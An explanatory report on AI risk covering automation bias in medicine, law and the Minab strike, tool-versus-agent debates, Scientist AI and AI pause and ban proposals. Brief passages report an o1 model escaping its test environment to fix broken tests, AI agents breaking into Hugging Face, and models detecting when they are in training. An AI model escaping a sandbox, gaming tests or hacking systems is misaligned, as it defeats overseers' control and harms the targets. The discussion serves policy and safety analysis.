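The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so a few odd cases could have shifted these percentages a lot. Like the Spanish family doctors, some of the radiologists would presumably have made the same mistakes unaided.

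Together, these studies make it likely that wrong advice from a language model worsens some doctors' diagnoses, though by less than the raw rates of agreement suggest.

### How a tenth of the cases can cause almost half the errors

The planted errors in these experiments were frequent and spread across the cases by design. A working system is more likely to be right almost everywhere and to fail on unusual cases, as one would expect of AI with uneven abilities. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 lie within its competence and it gets 95% of them right. The other 100 lie outside its competence, and it gets 60% of those right. The numbers of errors are:

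900 × 0.05 = 45

100 × 0.40 = 40

Almost half of the 85 errors occur in a tenth of the cases. The system is right 91.5% of the time overall, so users get little warning of this from its average accuracy.

Suppose a person reviews every answer. A careful reviewer who catches half of the errors misses about 42, while a trusting reviewer who catches a tenth misses about 76. A hospital that measured only the system's accuracy would not notice the difference.

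It would help to know which 100 cases the system handles badly. A person who took over those cases and got 90% of them right would make 10 errors instead of 40. The table shows how many errors would then get through.

| | Careful reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System handles all 1,000 cases | 42.5 | 76.5 |
| System handles 900 cases, a person handles 100 | 32.5 | 50.5 |

Handing over the difficult cases prevents 26 errors when the reviewer is trusting but only 10 when the reviewer is careful. Most organisations can't count on their reviewers staying careful all year, so this supports Dennett's proposal that operators should have to find a system's gaps before using it.

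### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and litigants cite court cases that a language model has made up, even though anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, collects court decisions about such material.

The database listed 712 cases at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of those decisions dated from 2025. On October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

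Charlotin generally counts only court decisions that found or implied that someone relied on invented material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of argument. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he includes some unconfirmed cases on his own judgement. Members of the public also send in cases, so the list can't be definitive, as *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) points out.

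The true number of filings with invented citations is almost certainly higher, because the list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. The count also can't show how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The count tripled in less than ten months, but this could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious judges or more people reporting cases to Charlotin.

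Even so, each confirmed case is a fairly clear example of over-trust, because a quick search would have exposed the fake. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January that these mistakes waste the opposing side's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and people still dispute how far it was to blame.

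The main account of the strike on an Iranian school comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is one of several causes. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian news report, also mentions the AI system Maven alongside old data and images. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

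Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

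David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still trust the AI too much and approve whatever it recommends, a problem known as automation bias.

Without the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside can say whether that happened in Minab. If human analysts using the same old images would have chosen the same target, the images were the main problem. Over-trust would be a much better explanation if Maven worked too quickly for anyone to look for newer images, or if officers assumed that it had already checked. Until this is known, the strike is weak evidence about automation bias.

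### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

Dennett also predicted that people would lose skills they no longer practised. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to AI performed without it.

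In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence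 in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

A less prominent result in the study makes skill loss look less certain. Doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors simply lost skill, the AI made up for only about half of the loss. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

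Other studies have found no loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, in more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and saw no decline in their performance without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. In the trial described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, the seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they lost it. The difference between the first and last figures was not significant. This doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because all the Polish doctors were experienced and may have had more skill to lose.

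In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort instead of losing ability. With AI watching for growths, a doctor might spend more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. Skill loss from AI is plausible, and aviation researchers have found something similar in pilots' manual flying, but nobody has yet established it in medicine.

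### People also ignore good advice

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call disuse or under-trust. This often develops after a machine has given too many false alarms. Among doctors who use language models, under-trust may be about as common as over-trust.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it got little of the benefit it could have given them. They may have dismissed its answers or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

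*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI's help was more encouraging. In the 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. But in both trials, the doctor and the AI together again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often 46 doctors rejected good AI advice and how often they accepted bad advice. Each doctor answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But doctors failed to correct a wrong answer 35.7% of the time when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer 35.4% of the time when the AI was wrong.

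Some studies find very little harm from wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 1,680 diagnoses before and after AI help. The help corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and made no correct ones wrong.

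*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Doctors whose patients had used a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from other doctors' notes, so they evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. A comparison of notes might still miss occasional mistakes that doctors made by following the chatbot.

A reviewer who trusts the system too little can do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. In the example with 1,000 cases, the system gets 915 right. A reviewer who caught half of its 85 errors but wrongly overturned 5% of its right answers would remove about 42 errors and add about 46. The hospital would have done slightly better without the reviewer. Telling people to distrust AI is therefore a poor remedy unless they can also tell when it is wrong.

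### Remedies that researchers have tested

The usual safeguard is to have a person check what the AI produces, and some laws require human oversight. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality points out that this assumes people will review the output effectively and consistently, which they often don't. Researchers have therefore tried to make people better reviewers.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a randomised trial. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. The score was the average of ratings by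 three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the cases than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is promising because the warnings showed doctors where to look instead of making them suspicious of everything. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. If all the models are wrong about the same rare disease, the light will be green when it should be red.

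Explanations have a more mixed record. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of this advantage may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of cases right compared with 75% otherwise. The benefit was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work that may explain the mixed results: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it in other cases.

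Citations can make people more likely to accept an AI's advice both when it is right and when it is wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors accepted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer 34.8% of the time if a citation seemed to support the AI, compared with 92.0% if none did. These last two figures rest on just 48 decisions, and the doctors judged the citations for themselves, so the study can't prove that the citations caused the difference. It does suggest that a convincing source for a wrong answer is more dangerous than no source.

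Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. Deciding first doesn't fully protect people either. The doctors in Chanda's study all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

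Training alone does not seem to be enough to prevent misplaced trust. The Pakistani doctors did worse when given flawed advice, even after their 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the course may have prevented some mistakes.

To counter skill loss, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. They don't report testing this. A hospital group could test it by randomly choosing which doctors get regular AI-free weeks, then comparing how many adenomas the two sets of doctors find without AI a year later.

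## Whether specialised tools could supply the benefits

Dennett wanted smart tools instead of artificial colleagues, and other opponents of general AI have described such tools in more detail. If tools could cure diseases and speed up science about as well as general AI, we would lose little by not building general AI. But "tool" in this debate can mean either a specialised program, such as one that reads mammograms, or a system that answers questions on any subject but never acts by itself. Only someone whose objection is limited to general agents could accept the second kind, because it is itself general AI.

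### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that a very capable AI could be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, rather than a single mind with goals of its own. He called this "comprehensive AI services". One system might translate documents and another design aircraft parts, while others would develop new services when people asked for them. Together they could do almost any intellectual work without any single system having to do it all.

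Drexler's best example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry. But each job starts with one text and ends with another, and training the system for quality and efficiency pushes it to spend all its computing on translating. Drexler concludes that broad knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

He also separates developing a system from using it. A company can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train a new driving program centrally, test it, and install the same fixed version in every car. Similarly, separate AI programs could speed up AI research by improving algorithms and training methods, so rapid progress would not require an agent that redesigns itself.

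Drexler's scheme allows agents with limited tasks. He admits that the services could help criminals, or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also thinks researchers need to study how to stop the collection of services from behaving like an agent.

Developers now often adapt one general language model for translation, coding and customer service instead of training a separate system for each. Drexler's later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But if many services share a general model, people who refuse to build general models will lose many of those services.

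### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at intellectual tasks). He reserves "AGI" for a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. This is a stricter standard than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who use a well-educated adult as the benchmark, and it excludes any system that only answers questions.

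According to *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter "Engineering the future", systems with only one of the properties cause the fewest problems, while those with two are more useful but take much more effort to manage. The table's rating for AlphaGo is Aguirre's own, and the ratings for the other two systems are inferences from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
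| AlphaGo | Low | Low: plays only Go | Very high at Go |
| Self-driving car | High: drives without human direction | Low: only drives | High at driving |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fairly high: can work alone for hours, but not reliably | High | High but uneven |

Astra is close to what Aguirre wants to prohibit. It would be less close if its developer let it answer questions but not operate a computer.

Aguirre would allow a wide range of tools, including general question-answering systems and even general systems that do not exceed human level. He also suggests combining parts that are each far from AGI. For instance, a language model could propose drug molecules, a chemistry program could predict how they behave, and a chemist could decide which ones to make.

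Where a tool has some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs. Longer proofs look more feasible after 2026, because AI models can now write very long proofs that a computer checks. However, "stops when someone presses this button" is much easier to define mathematically than "does no harm".

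Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks people can afford to wait. He is only moderately confident that societies could manage the tools. He thinks they probably could if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but frontier models are already well beyond that.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to be dangerous. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

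The system combines a world model, which proposes theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The game of Go shows why separating them might help. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. The inference machine could similarly learn from imaginary cases generated by the world model, so it would need less real data.

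The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second favours simple theories, and halves with each extra bit it takes to write the theory down. To answer a question, the system averages over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

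Suppose two equally simple theories explain a drug's trial results equally well. One implies a 40% chance of liver damage and the other implies none. Scientist AI would estimate a 20% chance. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, so the resulting model could confidently predict no liver damage.

In principle, each question has only one correct probability given the data, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. But a neural network can only approximate that probability, so some error is still possible.

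Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers and to check other AI systems, blocking any action that is too likely to cause harm. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then carrying out the answers. Another copy of Scientist AI could block dangerous questions, but they say technical measures alone would not be enough.

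### What LawZero has done since

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents LawZero's main published result, a mathematical safety argument.

The design depends on two ideas. One is to rewrite the training data so that a claim such as "this drug is safe" becomes "this company wrote that this drug is safe". The system then has to explain why the company wrote it, and the drug's safety is only one possible explanation. The other is never to reward the system in training for what happens after people receive its answers, so it gets no practice at manipulating them.

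Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar errors on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

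Their example of why *R* might be tiny is a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the checker might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

The share depends heavily on whether the mistakes are independent. If a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the theorem requires *R* and *C* to be small, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

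The paper also specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and it leaves efficient calculation of the probabilities to future work. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

LawZero has also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It reports that when researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training.

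### Why tools might turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push people from tools to agents. People who use a map program want directions only as a means of getting somewhere. Having a human approve each step also slows the program down. If human approval takes up half the time of each share-trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

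Human oversight can also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's more original claim is that agents also learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. Similarly, statisticians who can check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop it with a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require.

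Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes the agent learns when acting doesn't help. The argument also doesn't address safety. Being able to act gives an agent more ways to do harm, just as being able to sign cheques gives an accountant more ways to steal.

Other writers suggest that tools could become agents even without competition. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a clever tool for the best plan, the plan might be to let the tool act, since it may be the most powerful resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

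Events since 2016 have mostly supported Branwen's prediction about competition. The leading companies now sell agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation's current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

### Replies to Branwen

Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand over decisions to AI systems where speed matters, as in battles and markets. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, which carry higher stakes and leave time to evaluate advice. This is convincing for a decision to start a war, but less so for a company's everyday decisions about prices, orders and staff, which could together commit it to a strategy that nobody chose.

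Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing good experiments does not require an agent. A predictor could estimate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty, and a scientist could then pick one. Language models also learn much of what they can do by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing what to study. But developers now also train them heavily on tasks that require action, presumably because it helps.

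Whether agents learn better than tools affects safety as well as profits. Bengio and colleagues say that a system guarding an agent must be at least as capable as the agent. If Branwen is right that agents learn better, Scientist AI could fall behind the agents it is supposed to check, unless governments held those agents back. Aguirre wants legal limits on AI development partly because he doesn't expect companies to choose tools on their own.

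### AlphaFold and the proofs of 2026

AlphaFold is the best evidence that specialised tools could supply the benefits expected of general AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and Google DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold did this without general knowledge or any goals beyond the calculation.

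Few problems suit a specialised system as well as predicting protein shapes. Biologists had already measured well over 100,000 of them for AlphaFold to learn from, and they could score each prediction against a measured shape. Someone still had to choose the problem. AlphaFold also can't decide which protein is worth targeting with a drug, or run the trial to find out whether the drug works.

The major mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from general models working as agents. This is strong evidence that generality and agency help with hard research, but weaker evidence that people must give such agents much freedom. A mathematical agent needs a computer and a proof checker, a narrow program that accepts or rejects each step. It doesn't need a bank account or a laboratory. Mathematicians don't have to trust the agent if they trust the checker.

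Medicine has no equivalent of the software that checks mathematical proofs. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that checking an answer in mathematics takes almost no effort, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik describes progress towards a full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision as still often anecdotal. Zitnik proposes that AI keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose the experiments.

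Slow experiments weaken Branwen's argument about speed. Suppose an experiment takes 21 days, and a scientist then takes a day to read the results and approve the next one. Removing the scientist cuts the cycle from 22 days to 21, so research goes about 5% faster. But if testing a software change takes a minute and a programmer takes an hour to approve it, removing the programmer makes the work 61 times as fast. Human approval therefore slows medicine, where Amodei expects some of the greatest benefits, much less than it slows software.

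Amodei expects the largest gains from an AI that does nearly all of a biologist's work, so speed is not the only issue. The arithmetic also depends on the scientist's approval being a useful check, but studies of doctors show that people often accept a machine's mistakes.

### A comparison at equal cost

A fair test would have to separate the value of generality from the value of agency, because AlphaFold has neither and the systems behind the 2026 proofs had both. Researchers could give four teams the same drug-discovery problem and the same total budget for computing, staff and laboratory work.

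| | Answers when asked | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | Programs that predict which molecules will work | A laboratory robot that chooses and tests molecules |
| **General** | A frontier model that only advises scientists | A frontier model that plans and runs the project |

After two years, an independent laboratory could count the promising drugs each team had found. The researchers should also record serious errors and unauthorised actions, and repeat the test in other fields.

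If the general adviser did as well as the general agent, people would lose little by refusing general agents. If the specialised programs also did as well, people could refuse general AI altogether. But if the general agent did much better, opponents would have to argue that its dangers outweighed the cures people would lose without it.

*AI Consilium* describes two medical trials that test part of this question. Their results count against assuming that a person with a general tool will do better than the AI alone. But the trials compared performance rather than what people could achieve for the same money, and judging cases is only a small part of running a hospital or finding a drug.

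The costs would be hard to divide fairly. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory work that other people had paid for. A frontier model is very expensive to train, but its developer can spread the expense over millions of users. A test that counted the full cost of training the frontier model against the drug project would almost certainly favour the specialised programs, while one that counted only the computing the project used might favour the general agent.

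## Pause, moratorium and ban proposals compared

Campaigners, legislators and company leaders have proposed many ways to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. People often call all of them "pausing AI", but they differ so much that work permitted under one could send a company's engineers to prison under another.

The best-known proposal is the open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an American bill, quotes the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Rep. Sherman's office later said that the pause did not happen.

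The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, sets conditions instead of a time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) proposes prohibiting a runaway to superintelligence and managing the powerful general systems that already exist. He would mainly limit computing power, because software crosses borders easily but the chips needed to train a frontier model are scarce, expensive and fairly easy to count. He would cap training a model at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and running one at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

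In November 2025, MIRI published a stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

Two proposals have reached legislatures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by the campaign group ControlAI in the same month, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

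Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", also from September 2026, is the mildest of the seven proposals. He wants legislation to slow but not stop frontier development, so that safety work can keep up.

| Proposal | What it prohibits | What triggers the rule | How long it lasts | What lifts it | Who enforces it | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training more powerful models | A model more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Not covered |
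| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No measurable threshold | Until its conditions hold | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Not covered |
| Aguirre's caps | Training or running larger systems | 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use | No fixed end | Governments changing the caps | Governments, helped by controls in the chips | Allowed, mostly under lighter rules |
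| MIRI's draft treaty | Larger training runs and some research | 10<sup>24</sup> operations in training | Until development can go ahead safely | A decision that it is safe | Member states, which would track chips | Current safe uses continue |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits; pauses other advanced AI | Superhuman or catastrophic ability, or one listed trait; 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the pause | Ban permanent, pause temporary | Repeal for the ban; a working department with clear rules for the pause | A new federal department and the courts | Allowed unless they have a listed trait |
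| Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Ability to defeat the state's authorities | Permanent | Repeal | The Home Secretary, inspectors and the courts | Allowed, but some skills bring restrictions |
| Amodei's pacing | Nothing outright | Frontier development outrunning safety work | While safety work needs to catch up | Safety work catching up | Government, through legislation | Not the target |

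### What the computing limits would allow

Aguirre's computing cap is a thousand times as high as MIRI's, although the three limits look similar on paper. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, and with 16, assuming each chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best and 40% of that in a real training run.

| Limit on training | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 16 chips |
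|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (MIRI) | 7 hours | 5 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (Sanders-Casar pause) | 3 days | 50 years |
| 10<sup>27</sup> (Aguirre) | 290 days | 5,000 years |

MIRI's draft would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The threshold is this low so that anyone hiding a smaller cluster would need about five years to exceed the draft's limit on training compute.

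Aguirre's cap would allow a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Sanders-Casar bill would pause it, and MIRI's treaty would prohibit it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the bill's pause would cover new models of that scale. AlphaFold needed far less computation than any of these limits.

An inspector can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do, but the count measures ability only roughly, and engineers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level every year, then after two years a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would produce a model that had once needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold models to the same level of ability.

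Aguirre wants much of the enforcement to happen in the chips. Phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and AI chips could use similar features to report their location, connect only to approved chips, or limit how fast a model runs. They could also require a new licence after a set number of operations, so a regulator could turn a model off by not renewing the licence. The few companies that make such chips would have to cooperate.

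Sanders has also proposed a much blunter limit on computing. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Data centres also run narrow AI, so this would slow a hospital's scan-reading program as well as a frontier model.

### Would the Sanders-Casar bill ban human-level AI?

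The sponsors have defined superintelligence in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under this definition, the ban would have covered human-level general AI.

The sponsors seem to have dropped the word "match" by the time they introduced the full bill on September 23. According to Stan, the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describe systems that exceed people. A separate definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

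On its own, the new wording would allow a general AI that matched people but didn't surpass them, though such a system might be hard to build. A machine that drafts a contract as well as a lawyer, but in ten seconds, beats the lawyer if speed counts as performance. The wording also doesn't specify which human sets the standard. A frontier model might beat the average adult in most intellectual domains but lose to the best specialist in each.

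These uncertainties matter little, because the bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it.

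AI research is intellectual work, so a general AI that matched people across most kinds of intellectual work could almost certainly do it, and its owner could run thousands of copies. The bill would therefore ban human-level general AI even without the word "match". The ban might not cover a system that matched people at everything except AI research, but it is hard to see how anyone would build a capable programmer with that one gap.

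### Would it ban today's models?

The other precursor traits in press reports include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and modifying one's own functions. One trait is enough, and current frontier models appear to have at least one.

Hacking is the clearest case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the break-in, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

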